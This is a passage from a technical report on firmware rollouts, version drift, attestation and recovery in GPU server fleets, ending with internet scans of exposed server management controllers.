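2. Update the rest in stages, and leave the floor where it is.
3. Observe the servers under normal work, including large training jobs, while the old version is still available.
4. Update the servers that missed their turn, along with spare and recovery images.
5. Raise the floor on the test group, restart it, and then raise the floor elsewhere in stages.

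HPE's instructions for updating the software on Cray supercomputers begin with a similar step. Administrators start with one "canary" node and confirm that it boots correctly, and HPE suggests a separate canary for each node configuration. They then update all the remaining nodes, which the job scheduler restarts when it is ready. Going straight from canaries to all the remaining nodes is reasonable for software that administrators can reinstall, but too abrupt for a change they can't undo.

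*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter plan for data centers in space, where repairs would be extremely difficult. After the canary and a fixed observation period, the update spreads one fault domain at a time, a fault domain being a group of machines that a single failure could disable. The system automatically returns to the old version if power, temperature, errors or performance go outside their limits, but it can't do so once the minimum version the hardware accepts has risen above the old one. The plan is untested, since nobody has operated a data center like this.

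Operators can use a common statistical rule to estimate roughly how long the observation period should be. If servers run for a total of *N* server-days without a particular fault, the operator can be about 95% confident that the fault occurs less than 3/*N* times per server per day. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 435 server-days. To rule out a new fault that would double this rate, an operator needs about 1,300 server-days without seeing it, which takes 13 days with 100 servers and more than four months with ten.

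Even 100 servers may not reveal a fault that appears only when thousands work together. The calculation also holds only if staff can tell the new fault from ordinary failures.

Waiting weakens security because the old version remains installable until the floor rises. If 13 days of observation follow a 30-day rollout, the old version can be reinstalled on the first updated servers for about six weeks. If attackers are already using the flaw, an operator might reasonably shorten the wait and accept a higher risk of faults.

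Some devices automatically raise the lowest security version number (SVN) they accept, as Caliptra does for its own firmware. Even the test group then can't go back after starting a release with a higher SVN. A longer observation period protects only the servers still waiting for the update, so the operator should keep the test group small enough to do without. If a fault appears when 5% of the fleet has the new release, the other 95% can stay on the old one while the maker prepares a fix.

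### When the update system is the weak point

An automated update system can reach the BMC of every server it manages, so a flaw in it can expose the whole fleet. On 22 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NICo. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that one was critical, five were high severity and eight were medium. The critical flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 and involved credentials written into the software, which are the same in every copy and can't simply be changed by an operator. Others included missing authentication for an important function and faulty certificate checks. The article mentions no attacks that used these flaws.

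Someone who took control of NICo could change BMC passwords, install firmware and restart servers. NICo's caps and update windows would offer little protection, because they are settings in the same system. The intruder could send a genuine but vulnerable old firmware version to every server on the site, and only a security floor in the devices themselves would stop that.

An honest mistake could also spread quickly. NICo's interface for updating a batch of racks takes an optional filter to select them, and without it the request applies to every rack on the site. The proposal for orbital data centers would require two people to approve any firmware change across a whole cluster. An operator on the ground could easily adopt the same rule.

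The 14 flaws affected every version of NICo up to 1.9, and NVIDIA fixed them in 2.0. NVIDIA's notes for 2.0 list new security features but none of the flaws, so an operator who read only those notes had no particular reason to upgrade quickly. Upgrading from a 0.x version also meant backing up a database, stopping changes to it and restoring it in a new place.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list a fix in version 0.8 for an earlier problem of this kind, a hard-coded credential in a debugging interface, though nothing connects it to the flaw disclosed in September. Version 2.1 made authentication the default for the administrators' web interface, which implies that operators of earlier versions had to turn it on themselves.

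By late October 2026, NVIDIA listed version 2.2 as current, 2.1 as in maintenance, and 2.0 as end-of-life. An operator who installed 2.0 in September to fix the flaws therefore had to upgrade again within about a month to stay on a supported version.

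## Version differences between nodes, from inventories and fault reports

During a staged firmware rollout, servers run different versions for weeks at a time. Operators have to be able to tell servers that are still scheduled for the update from those the rollout missed, because only the missed ones need repair. Other version differences are permanent because the hardware differs, so each hardware model needs its own firmware baseline.

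### Differences that operators expect

A planned version difference should end when the rollout does. Meta's *From ASIC to Fleet* reports rollout times for fbnic, a network card the company designed for its ordinary servers. One urgent fix reached 96% of servers in five weeks, while another release, which relied on maintenance trains alone, took ten weeks to reach about the same share. Running two versions is normal during a rollout, but any server still on the old one afterwards has drifted.

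Hardware models can need different firmware even when almost everything else matches. NVIDIA lists the same operating system, drivers and network-card firmware for its GB200 and GB300 racks, but lists firmware bundle 1.3.2 for the GB200 and 1.0.1 for the GB300. A script that treated the highest version number as current would wrongly report every GB300 rack as out of date. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Meta has to keep baselines for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerators, all of which it runs in large numbers.

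Small hardware differences add to the number of firmware baselines. According to *nvidia-pcm* (2026), GPU servers in one product family often share at least 90% of their design, but a different GPU count or board identifier used to require a separate firmware build, with its own tests and release cycle. The paper describes software that identifies the variant at start-up, so one image can serve several variants.

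### How servers fall behind by accident

Meta's maintenance trains skipped any sled with a server in repair, which left 5–10% of the fbnic fleet on old firmware with each release.

A fault can block the update that would fix it. About 3% of the fbnic cards had a bug that stopped servers from booting over the network. Those servers went into repair, so the trains skipped the sleds that needed the new firmware. The normal update process also depended on network booting. Meta's engineers say that gaps like these turned a one-week fix into a six-week recovery.

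Meta also couldn't see how far the fix had spread. Its monitoring recorded only the firmware each card was running, so a card that had stored the fix but not activated it looked the same as a card without it. Meta now records both the running and stored versions, since recording only the stored version would make a card that still needed a reset look fixed.

New servers arrive with whatever firmware the factory installed. *EROICA* (2025) describes a similar software problem, in which machines newly added to a cluster had an outdated monitoring program that failed to detect their hardware fault. Some operators test every new or repaired server before using it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 2 to 2.5 hour stress test of the GPUs, processor and network links. A server with old firmware could easily pass this kind of test, so it makes sense to compare firmware versions at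 the same point.

Cloud customers can get different firmware without an update. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a Microsoft training system in which Azure moves a virtual machine to another physical host after a hardware failure. Microsoft's team treats the moved machine as a new node and retests it before giving it work. A customer who doesn't do this may think the server is the same, although its firmware could have changed. This is one way the "invisible" differences that Hoffman and Smith warn about can arise.

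### When a replacement part doesn't match

A replacement part can be older or newer than the fleet's baseline. Suppose an operator has approved release 5.2, which has SVN 6, and three spare GPUs arrive:

| Firmware on the spare | Its SVN | Its security floor | Will it load release 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4 | 4 | Yes, perhaps after an intermediate release |
| 5.4 | 6 | 6 | Yes, if the maker allows the downgrade |
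| 5.6 | 8 | 8 | No, because SVN 6 is below the floor |

The third spare's floor might be 8 because the maker set it at the factory, or because someone tested the part with release 5.6, which raised the floor automatically. If the GPU checks the SVN before writing anything, it rejects release 5.2 and continues running 5.6. The GPU still works, but an automated updater may keep retrying an update that can never succeed.

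The operator can approve 5.6 as an exception for that one GPU, unless all the GPUs in a server must run the same firmware version, as AMD requires for its Instinct models. In that case, the other seven must also move to 5.6. If their floors also rise automatically, none of the eight can return to 5.2, and the whole server will run a different version from the rest of the fleet until the baseline reaches 5.6. It may be easier to hold the spare back until then or ask the supplier for an older one.

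This could affect many servers. If an operator with 2,000 eight-GPU servers replaced 2% of its GPUs in a year, it would install 320 spares. If each went into a different server, 16% of the servers would contain one.

It helps to check a spare's security floor before installing it, and operators can do this with the ConnectX-8, one of NVIDIA's newer network cards. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card can report minimum SVNs for its network firmware and for the firmware and boot loader of a component called the PSC. The operator can compare these minimums with the SVNs of the approved release. The card therefore keeps security floors, although they are missing from the release notes in which NVIDIA rules out downgrades below version 40.45.1020. Cards that use version 1.2.0 of NVIDIA's measurement list don't report their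 floors, which first appear in version 1.3.0.

A spare with old firmware is easier to fix but potentially more dangerous. It may bring back a vulnerability or fault that the fleet fixed months ago, such as the drive bug that stopped Meta's training job. Updating the spare before it joins the cluster replaces the old firmware but may not raise its floor. If the operator raised the fleet's floors with a separate command, the spare needs that command too. Otherwise it will show the same version as its neighbors but still accept vulnerable images that they would reject.

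### Comparing versions with a baseline

The usual way to find drift is to read the installed versions through each server's BMC and compare them with the baseline. NVIDIA's upgrade workflow for NVLink switches makes this comparison both before and after an update, although it reads the versions through the switch's operating system:

1. It reads the versions of the operating system and every firmware component that are running.
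2. It looks up the bundle assigned to that switch and finds the components that differ.
3. It backs up the switch's configuration, and stops if the configuration has itself drifted.
4. It checks that the switch will request the right files, then resets it to factory settings so that it reinstalls its software and firmware. This can take up to 120 minutes.
5. It reads the versions again. If any are wrong, it reboots the switch once, in case the new firmware is installed but not active.
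6. If the versions are still wrong, it reports a failure, because more reboots won't help.

The comparison depends on an accurate and complete baseline. In NVIDIA's sample, the BIOS package is numbered 250710.1.1, but the switch should report the version as 0ACTV_00.01.018, so someone has to record that the two correspond. The file name of the sample programmable logic package gives revision numbers for four parts, but the baseline lists only the first, so a check against that entry could miss a mismatch in the other three.

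Regular monitoring finds drift that appears between updates. Every five minutes, Meta records each server's network-card firmware, BIOS and kernel versions alongside its network errors, so engineers can compare errors between versions. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, checks that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent. Cloud tenants can use it as well as owners, so some customers should be able to see GPU firmware information that their provider doesn't show them. Its agent is read-only, so the operator still has to correct any drift it finds.

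An ordinary version report is weak evidence if an intruder may control the BMC. The BMC's own software produces the report, so someone who controls that software can make it show the approved version for every part.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is harder to fake because the device signs its own report. For a GPU, the process is roughly as follows, based on NVIDIA's account of Fleet Intelligence and a developer's summary in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

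1. **Challenge.** The operator's software generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and asks the GPU for a report that includes it.
2. **Measurement.** A processor inside the GPU collects measurements of the firmware and driver. Many are hashes, which change completely if even one bit of the image changes.
3. **Signature.** The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its own key.
4. **Identity check.** The verifier, which is the program that judges the report, confirms that the GPU's certificate leads back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
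5. **Signature check.** The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature. It also checks the nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
6. **Comparison.** It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has published for that firmware.
7. **Decision.** It accepts or rejects the GPU under the operator's rules.

Root-of-trust chips use a similar process for other parts. On NVIDIA's NVLink switch tray, the BMC requests the measurements and a separate chip signs them. A compromised BMC can block or delay the report, but it can't change a version without invalidating the signature. Attestation may still miss an intruder who takes over the running BMC software without altering the stored image, since the image's hash would stay the same.

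NVIDIA publishes its reference values through a public service, with a separate file for each product and firmware release. In a worked example from April 2025, IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* examines the file for one ConnectX-7 card running firmware 28.39.4082. The file contains a short version field and four hashes. The ConnectX-8 reports more, including its firmware version numbers, its SVNs and whether debugging is enabled. For GPUs, NVIDIA produces the reference file as part of each VBIOS build.

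The ConnectX-8 reference file has no expected value for the security floor, which is sensible because two good cards can have different floors. But NVIDIA specifies that verifiers for its switch trays should ignore any measurement without a reference value. A verifier that treated network cards the same way would never detect a mismatched floor, so the operator has to check for one separately.

Routine updates can also make attestation fail. NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for both NVSwitch chips in a tray, because they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. In its reference values, NVIDIA also assumes that both stored copies of a component's firmware are identical. A check during an update could therefore report a mismatch on a healthy switch, so the operator should wait until both chips and the spare copies are up to date before checking.

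### Refusing old firmware without raising the floor

Old firmware can pass attestation because it is genuine and its reference file may still be available. The certificate for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 reference files doesn't expire until the end of 2039, so the signature on a file for today's firmware could still be valid long after that firmware has become unsafe. To keep old versions out, the verifier also needs a list of the versions the operator currently accepts.

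During a rollout, that list might contain releases 5.2 and 5.3. A server running 5.1 would still start, because its security floor allows it, but the operator's software could refuse to give it jobs, network access or the keys to encrypted data. The operator can change this rule in minutes and make exceptions, neither of which is possible with fuses. The list is therefore especially useful in the weeks when an operator is testing a new release and isn't ready to raise the floor.

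The rule works only if every job depends on the check. An attacker who reinstalls 5.1 just after a daily check could have almost a day before the next one. Since old firmware also needs a reset before it runs, checking each server whenever it restarts would eliminate most of that time. Fleet Intelligence can run checks daily or on demand, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It only monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

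### What drift does to performance and reliability

The clearest measurements of a firmware difference come from a very small system. In early 2026, owners of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, compared network speeds in the forum thread *One of Four DGX Sparks Shows ~35% Lower NCCL Bandwidth*. On Asus's version of the machine, users measured about 15.6 GB/s with new firmware and 24.3 GB/s after returning to the previous release. NVIDIA found the cause and issued a fix, but at first only for machines sold under its own name, so an owner with one NVIDIA machine and three MSI machines had to wait for MSI to release the fix.

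The network card's firmware version did not help find the fault, because it was 28.45.4028 both on a machine that had just taken the update and on the machine that had returned to full speed. An inventory that covered only network cards would have shown no difference between a fast machine and a slow one.

Evidence from large clusters is less direct. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) traces some failures and slowdowns to firmware on GPU boards, network cards and PCIe switches. The most frequent fault was a PCIe link dropping to a lower speed, which could slow an application by from a few percent to a factor of two. IBM hadn't found the cause, but resetting the device fixed at least 95% of cases. A reset normally leaves the firmware version unchanged, so a version mismatch is unlikely to fully explain the fault.

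Several recent studies trace slow servers to causes other than firmware version differences. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) found that poor processor settings could cut the speed of training jobs at Amazon by up to 15%. A failed network adapter lengthened each training step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds. In one server, a GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz while another at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz. The study did not measure firmware versions as a cause.

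NVIDIA routinely sees partners' clusters run 8% to 12% slower than its own reference systems with the same hardware, often because of settings in the BIOS, operating system and communication software. On one H100 cluster that was 12% slower, changing a BIOS power setting recovered about 4%. Servers with the same BIOS version can have different settings, so comparing versions wouldn't have found this problem.

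GPUs also differ in speed even when nothing is wrong. *PRISM* (2025) measured differences of 1.64% to 14.04% in how long GPUs across a fleet took to do the same work. A server that is 5% slower than its neighbors may therefore just have slower chips.

None of these studies compares otherwise identical GPU servers running different firmware, so they can't show how much computing time a large fleet loses to drift. Even good operator records could be misleading, because servers often miss updates after a fault, and that fault may be why the servers with old firmware are slower. A better test is to change the firmware on one server and run the same job again, as the Asus owner did. This won't work if the server's security floor blocks the older version.

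Some faults corrupt data without slowing anything down. A bug in the firmware of the fbnic network card sometimes wrote data to the wrong place in a server's memory. Meta's engineers spent two to three weeks tracing the corruption to the card and finding a way to reproduce it. An important clue was that only servers with that card were affected. The fixed firmware was ready five weeks after the investigation opened and took about six more to reach the whole fleet, so Meta blocked off the affected memory to protect servers in the meantime.

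Mismatched versions can also lead engineers to blame the wrong component. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes jobs that crashed with a new library for exchanging data between GPUs but ran normally with NVIDIA's. Users blamed the new library, but the jobs crashed because it had been built for a different version of NVIDIA's library. This was a software mismatch, though mismatched firmware could presumably cause the same confusion.

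*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that mixing firmware during a rollout can corrupt a model's training without any visible error. It bases this on the claim that thousands of devices can't reliably agree to switch versions at the same instant if some of them may fail. But an operator can stop a job, update its servers at different times and restart it once they all match. The paper gives no measured case of such corruption, and Meta's training clusters have run with mixed firmware for years. However, Meta tests that versions work together, and an operator that doesn't would be taking a bigger risk.

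### How much uniformity to aim for

Faults are easier to trace when every server has the same firmware, because engineers can rule out version differences as the cause. If ten components each have two versions in service, a server can have any of 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all on a full-size training job.

If every server runs the same firmware, a bad release affects all of them. One DGX Spark owner updated another maker's machine to match NVIDIA's and regretted it, because the update made the machine slower. Keeping one machine on the old release would have preserved a working system and allowed a direct comparison. In a large fleet, updating a few servers first and comparing them with the rest could reveal a slowdown before it affected most servers.

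A reasonable compromise is to allow two firmware versions for each component, the current one and the next, and to set a date for dropping the older one. Servers in the same job should match where possible, especially if the maker hasn't tested the two versions together. The operator can treat any third version as drift, along with any server still on the older version after that date.

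## Failed updates and how devices are recovered

Some servers drift from the baseline because an update failed on them. The repair depends mainly on how much of the device still works.

| State of the device | Common causes | What the operator does | Does someone have to touch the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the update and keeps running the old firmware | Wrong package, server off, SVN below the floor | Fixes the cause and tries again | No |
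| Has stored the new firmware but still runs the old | Wrong kind of reset | Does the right reset | Only if nobody can cut the power remotely |
| Starts from its spare image | Damaged main image | Reinstalls the main image | No |
| Starts only in a recovery mode | No usable image | Sends it a signed image | Sometimes |
| Doesn't start | Broken hardware, no working recovery mode | Cuts the power, then replaces the part | Usually |

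### Refused updates

A device often refuses an update because the operator made a simple mistake. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting an Unsuccessful Firmware Update*, for the DGX B200, describes a case where an operator sends the motherboard package to the GPU tray. The error message lists the resolution as "None", but the operator only has to choose the right file and try again.

Another such mistake is starting Dell's H100 baseboard update while the server is off. The problem affects the PowerEdge XE8640, XE9640 and XE9680. The remedy is to turn the server on and repeat the update. Dell's notice, last revised on 16 May 2026, does not include the number of failures.

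The operating system can also block an update. On the XE8640, updates to the GPUs' root-of-trust chips can fail when Secure Boot is on, because Linux then restricts the direct hardware access that the installer needs. Dell tells administrators to turn Secure Boot off in the BIOS. They should turn it on again afterwards, since a script that omits this step would leave the server without a check on its boot programs. On DGX H100 servers with an older Linux kernel, the driver can't read an Intel network adapter's flash in time, so administrators need to update the kernel before the adapter.

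Updates sometimes fail for no obvious reason. A log that NVIDIA published shows an update to a DGX H100's BMC root of trust stopping at 98% on 19 August 2023. NVIDIA advises retrying, which takes only about 25 minutes for the BMC or 11 for the GPU tray. Operators have to rewrite the firmware on the whole tray even if only one GPU needs repair.

Automated retries need a limit, because some updates will never succeed. For example, NVIDIA says the DGX H100's retimers can't be downgraded from bundle 26.07.2 to an earlier one, and it documents the same restriction for the B200.

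### Firmware that doesn't activate

After one GPU firmware update on Dell servers, two NVSwitch chips and a network device that manages NVLink stayed on their old versions. Administrators had power-cycled the servers remotely with a method Dell recommended. According to BugZero, a service that republishes makers' defect notices, Dell's engineers traced the problem to a limitation in the iDRAC, the server's management controller. A different Redfish command works, as does physically cutting the power. At ten minutes per server, an operator with 2,000 affected servers could save more than 300 hours of technicians' time by using that command instead of cutting the power by hand.

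NVIDIA's own software can also display the wrong reset instruction. After a ConnectX-7 update on a DGX H100, it shows a message to reboot, but for firmware 28.36.1010 and later, the new version loads only after a full power cycle.

A version check can also make a successful update look like a failed one. The DGX H100's BMC usually takes three minutes to become available after a power cycle, but can take ten. In rare cases, it reports wrong versions for the GPU tray while the server is starting. A script should therefore wait until start-up has finished before treating a mismatch as a failed update.

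### Spare images

A device with room for two firmware images can write the new one over the copy it isn't using. If the power fails halfway through, the image it was already using is still intact, and the device starts from that.

The AI accelerator maker Tenstorrent also gives new firmware a trial run. According to its *Bootloader Architecture*, new firmware for the Blackhole chip's management controller has to mark itself as confirmed after it starts. If it doesn't, the boot loader erases it at the next restart and loads a recovery image instead. Normal updates never change the recovery image, so a bad release can't damage it, but it may be very old by the time a device loads it.

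According to Microchip's *Assets*, a spare can hold a copy of the current image, the previous version, a restore point chosen by an administrator, or the factory image. A copy of the current image protects against damaged flash, but it has the same bugs as the original. The previous version also protects against a bad release, but it brings back any security holes that the release fixed. Microchip warns that an attacker could use recovery to downgrade a device.

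After an update, the root-of-trust chip in NVIDIA's servers copies the new firmware into a second partition, a process NVIDIA calls background copy. NVIDIA turned this on for the DGX H100 and H200 in BMC release 23.09.20. In designs of this kind, the chip checks the main image at start-up and uses the second copy if the check fails. NVIDIA's instructions cover how to fill the second partition, but not exactly when the chip uses it.

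On GB200 and GB300 systems, operators can also start the copy to the spare slot themselves. In a December 2025 sample run in NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components*, copying the BMC's image took about seven and a half minutes. The spare slot showed no version during that time, so the BMC may have had no usable spare. The copy can't run during a firmware update, so a script that starts one update right after another could leave old images in the spare slots.

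The spare presumably still contains the previous release until the copy runs. An operator testing a new version might want to keep the previous release there for a few days. NVIDIA's switches have a setting for automatic copying, which would let an operator delay the copy.

### Recovery through the BMC

If neither stored image works, the device needs one from outside. OCP's recovery specification lets a BMC send firmware over the server's management bus, the slow internal connection the BMC uses to control other parts. Caliptra implements this specification. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* has the ROM set up the recovery connection before any updatable firmware runs, so the connection should still work if everything in flash is corrupt.

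CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes roughly these steps:

1. The device reports that it is in recovery mode and waiting for an image.
2. The BMC reads the device's identity, so that it can send the right firmware.
3. The BMC sends the image in small pieces, each with a checksum. If the device's buffer is full, it turns away the next piece until it has room.
4. The BMC tells the device to activate the image.
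5. The device checks the image cryptographically.
6. If the check succeeds, the device starts the image or asks for the next one. If it fails, the device reports an error and the BMC stops.

CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow* uses much the same recovery procedure to load firmware from a local flash chip during a normal boot. This is good because operators rarely test a recovery path that they use only in emergencies.

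The management bus is too slow for large images. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) puts its speed in data centers at 400 kilobits per second or less. At 400 kilobits per second, a 200 KB image takes about four seconds and a 16 MB image takes more than five minutes. Recovery therefore usually has two stages, according to *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025). The BMC first sends a small image over the OCP connection, then sends the full firmware by the normal PLDM method once the small image is running.

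In August 2025, Joseph was proposing to add this to OpenBMC, the open-source BMC software, so it was not yet a standard feature there. Some makers also have their own recovery protocols, so an operator with a mixed fleet may need several procedures.

OCP's reset command can also force a device into recovery mode at its next restart. This helps when firmware starts but is too faulty to accept an update, and it doesn't require anyone to open the server.

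Sampath proposes removing the need for flash on each device, because flash chips wear out and technicians usually can't replace them on site. A central root-of-trust chip would send every device its firmware each time the server starts. This would avoid damaged or outdated backup copies of firmware on the devices. However, startup would probably take longer, and a fault in the central chip could stop every device.

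All of this requires a working BMC. Lenovo's *BMC Recovery* describes an automatic process that installs and starts a recovery image when the BMC won't start. The administrator can set the number of retries and the address of a server that stores the image. American Megatrends International (2025) has patented a method in which the BMC gets a fallback image from another source if both the main and recovery images fail. The patent doesn't show that any server uses this method.

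### Livefish and NVIDIA's network cards

NVIDIA's update tool for ConnectX cards writes each new image to a different place in flash from the old one, so an interrupted update leaves the old image intact. This method, which NVIDIA calls fail-safe burning, isn't possible on a blank flash chip. On many cards, the commands that change network addresses aren't fail-safe either.

If corrupt firmware keeps a card from starting properly, the administrator can use a mode called livefish, in which the card starts without loading firmware from flash but can still accept a new image. NVIDIA's *Booting HCA Device in Livefish Mode* explains how to force the mode on boards that support it. A technician powers off the machine, connects two pins on the card with a jumper and turns the machine on again.

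Recording each card's board identifier, called a PSID, before a failure helps with recovery. NVIDIA distributes firmware in archives that cover many cards, and the administrator must supply the PSID to use one on a card in livefish mode. The tool installs whichever image matches, so a wrong PSID could give the card firmware for a different board. The archive also lacks data specific to each card, so this method fails if that data is damaged too.

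A card can also identify itself as a working device while running no valid firmware, a state NVIDIA calls Zombiefish mode. An inventory that only counts cards would miss this fault. NVIDIA added a way to recover such cards in version 4.30 of its tools, and since version 4.35 the tools' detailed status list has also marked devices that are in recovery mode.

Optical cables have their own firmware, and a failed update can cut off the connection needed to repair them. Some InfiniBand switches have no separate management connection, so administrators reach them through the same cables. NVIDIA warns that if administrators update all of a switch's cables at once and the links don't come back, they lose contact with the switch "permanently". It recommends updating half the cables, checking them, and then updating the rest. Each cable takes about two minutes to update.

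A device that doesn't respond in any mode is bricked, meaning it no longer starts and the normal update method can't repair it. A full power cut is still worth trying. If that fails, the operator usually has to replace the card or board.

### When the security floor blocks recovery

Rollback protection also applies to recovery, because otherwise an attacker could damage the main image and let the device recover to a vulnerable one. CHIPS Alliance lists the recovery connection as a route an attacker might control, so an image that arrives over it must still meet the minimum version. Kelly also requires every recovery path to check signatures.

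Suppose a device's main image is damaged and the maker's newest release has SVN 6. Whether the device recovers depends on its floor, its spare and the image that the BMC sends:

| Floor | Spare image | Image from the BMC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SVN 5 | Not needed | The device starts from the spare |
| 6 | SVN 5 | SVN 6 | The device rejects the spare but accepts the BMC's image |
| 6 | SVN 5 | SVN 5 | The device rejects both, and the operator has to send the newest release |
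| 7 | SVN 6 | SVN 6 | The device rejects both, and only a new release from the maker will start it |

Updating the spare before raising the floor would prevent the middle two cases. The operator also has to update the recovery images stored on the BMC or another server. These are easy to forget because they don't appear in a device's firmware inventory. An image like Tenstorrent's, which normal updates never replace, would need its own update or a separate, lower floor. However, a lower floor could let an attacker return to an old recovery image.

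In the last case, the hardware works but the minimum SVN is too high, perhaps because someone entered the wrong number on a chip that lets its user set the minimum, as one of Microchip's does. Firmware that is already running would normally continue until the next restart, since the check happens at start-up. An operator who notices the mistake before then should avoid restarting the affected servers until the maker has signed a release with an SVN of at least 7. If the operator made the same change across the whole fleet, a power cut could leave every server unable to restart.

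Some devices let administrators check for this in advance. NVIDIA's tool can show the SVN stored in a network card's fuses, the SVN of the image in its flash, and when the card will raise the fuse value to match the image's. NVIDIA's switch BMCs also have a command that shows the minimum security version.

### Updates that succeed but install faulty firmware

None of these recovery methods helps if the new firmware starts normally and then malfunctions. Version 7.20.30.00 of Dell's iDRAC firmware made the fans in XE9680 servers with A100 GPUs run constantly at full speed. Dell found that the release had added an unsupported sensor to the table that controls cooling. The device would have passed a start-up check, so a spare image or a trial run like Tenstorrent's wouldn't have caught the fault. Dell's remedy is to install a newer release, 7.20.60.50.

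A corrected release may not reach every GPU model at once. Dell's notice about GPUs that disappear from XE9680 servers lists HGX firmware bundle 1.5.0 for the H100 and H200. The entry for the H800 and H20 was still "TBD" when Dell last revised the notice on 21 May 2026, 16 months after CoreWeave began installing bundle 1.5.0 on its servers. The notice may be out of date, but an owner of H800 or H20 GPUs would have to ask Dell which version to use.

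### How many failures to expect

Suppose one server update in 1,000 fails. A fleet of 2,000 servers would then average two failures per release, or eight a year with four releases. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures in a given release is about 14%, and the chance of five or more is about 5%. Five failures would be a good reason to pause the rollout and look for a common cause.

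Failed updates waste little computing time. If each failed server has eight GPUs and is out of service for a day, two failures waste 384 GPU-hours, about 1% of the 32,000 that the update itself takes up.

The result changes a lot if the failure rate applies to each part instead of each server. Rewriting every timed part of a DGX H100 takes 17 updates per server, counting the GPU tray as one. At one failure per 1,000 parts, that gives 34 failures across the fleet. Updating only the BMC and BIOS, the two timed parts with new firmware in July 2026, gives four, so skipping unchanged parts reduces repairs as well as update time.

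These rates are assumptions, because makers and operators rarely publish real ones. NVIDIA and Dell don't give any in their notices. Meta's figure of 3% for network cards that couldn't boot over the network describes a bug in firmware already in use, not failed updates. Manuals describe how recovery should work but not how often it succeeds.

An operator can measure its own failure rate, but a small test group gives only a loose upper limit. If 100 servers update without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3%, which would still allow up to 60 failures in the full fleet. After 2,000 updates without a failure, that limit falls to 0.15%. Refused updates are worth counting separately from devices that needed a technician, because an operator can easily handle dozens of refusals but may not have dozens of spare boards.

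## Why vulnerable firmware stays in use, from network scans and case histories

A failed update usually leaves an error in a log, so the operator knows which server to repair. Other servers keep vulnerable firmware because nobody has tried to update them, or because the manufacturer hasn't finished the fix. Network scans give a rough idea of how many BMCs have known weaknesses, and the histories of individual flaws show how the time between a report and a fix was spent.

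### What the scans found

The largest recent scan is in *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk by the security researcher HD Moore. Moore collected 170,869 internet addresses, mostly from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and tested them with his own scanner; 126,151 answered. About two-thirds of those were BMCs, and 22% appeared to be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Moore left the decoys in his totals, so his percentages of all hosts are somewhat low.

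In all, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI, a management protocol older than Redfish. Moore checked them for three weaknesses that have been public since 2013:

- 59.4% gave out a password hash to anyone who asked, before any login. An attacker can then test guesses on another computer, and the BMC never sees a failed login.
- 18.7% accepted a login with no identity.
- 1.7% opened a session with no password.

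The security company Lava got a similar result, finding 36,872 exposed controllers, of which 24,650 gave out a password hash, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Moore also ran his tests on 130,448 devices from companies' internal inventories.

| Scan | Answered IPMI | Gave out a hash | Accepted a login with no identity | Opened a session with no password |
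|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, internet | 36,872 | 66.9% | About one in six, by a different test | Not given |
| Moore, internet | 40,634 | 59.4% | 18.7% | 1.7% |
| Moore, company networks | 72,996 | 84.7% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Moore's slides also contain a second set of internet totals, in which 50,945 hosts answered IPMI and 23,288 returned a hash. Those totals would make the share 46%, so "about half to two-thirds" is a safer summary than 59.4%.

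More BMCs were probably exposed in 2013. Moore cites a census from that year by Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman, who found about 100,000 and judged roughly 40% vulnerable. Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted more than 35,000 from Supermicro alone. The total number of exposed BMCs may have fallen by more than half in 13 years, though the researchers used different methods.

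Moore warns of strong survivor bias in the internet figures. The machines that remain exposed aren't typical, presumably because attackers or owners soon deal with the weakest ones. A server on a company's internal network can stay badly configured for much longer.

### Why the scans reveal little about firmware

The most common weakness in these scans comes from the IPMI specification, not from old firmware. The specification requires the BMC to send the password hash before login, so a BMC fails the test whether its firmware dates from this month or from 2014. Dell calls this "an inherent problem with the specification", as quoted in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

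A better IPMI specification is unlikely. Dan Farmer, who published the flaw in 2013, notes in *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* that the last version came out in 2015. Operators can instead turn IPMI off, block access to it or choose passwords that are too hard to guess. The other two weaknesses are settings, which an administrator can correct without new firmware.

Exposed BMCs also aren't a representative sample of GPU fleets, because the scan counts even a single badly configured server but misses any on a closed management network. An operator with 10,000 servers on such a network adds nothing to the count. BTW Media points out that Lava counted addresses at a single moment, not servers, data centers or customers.

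Lava tested two servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines and permits such tests. Both still had their factory passwords, which Lava recovered. The company fixed the problem after Lava reported it. Two servers at one company are enough to show that factory passwords can be left in place, but not how often this happens.

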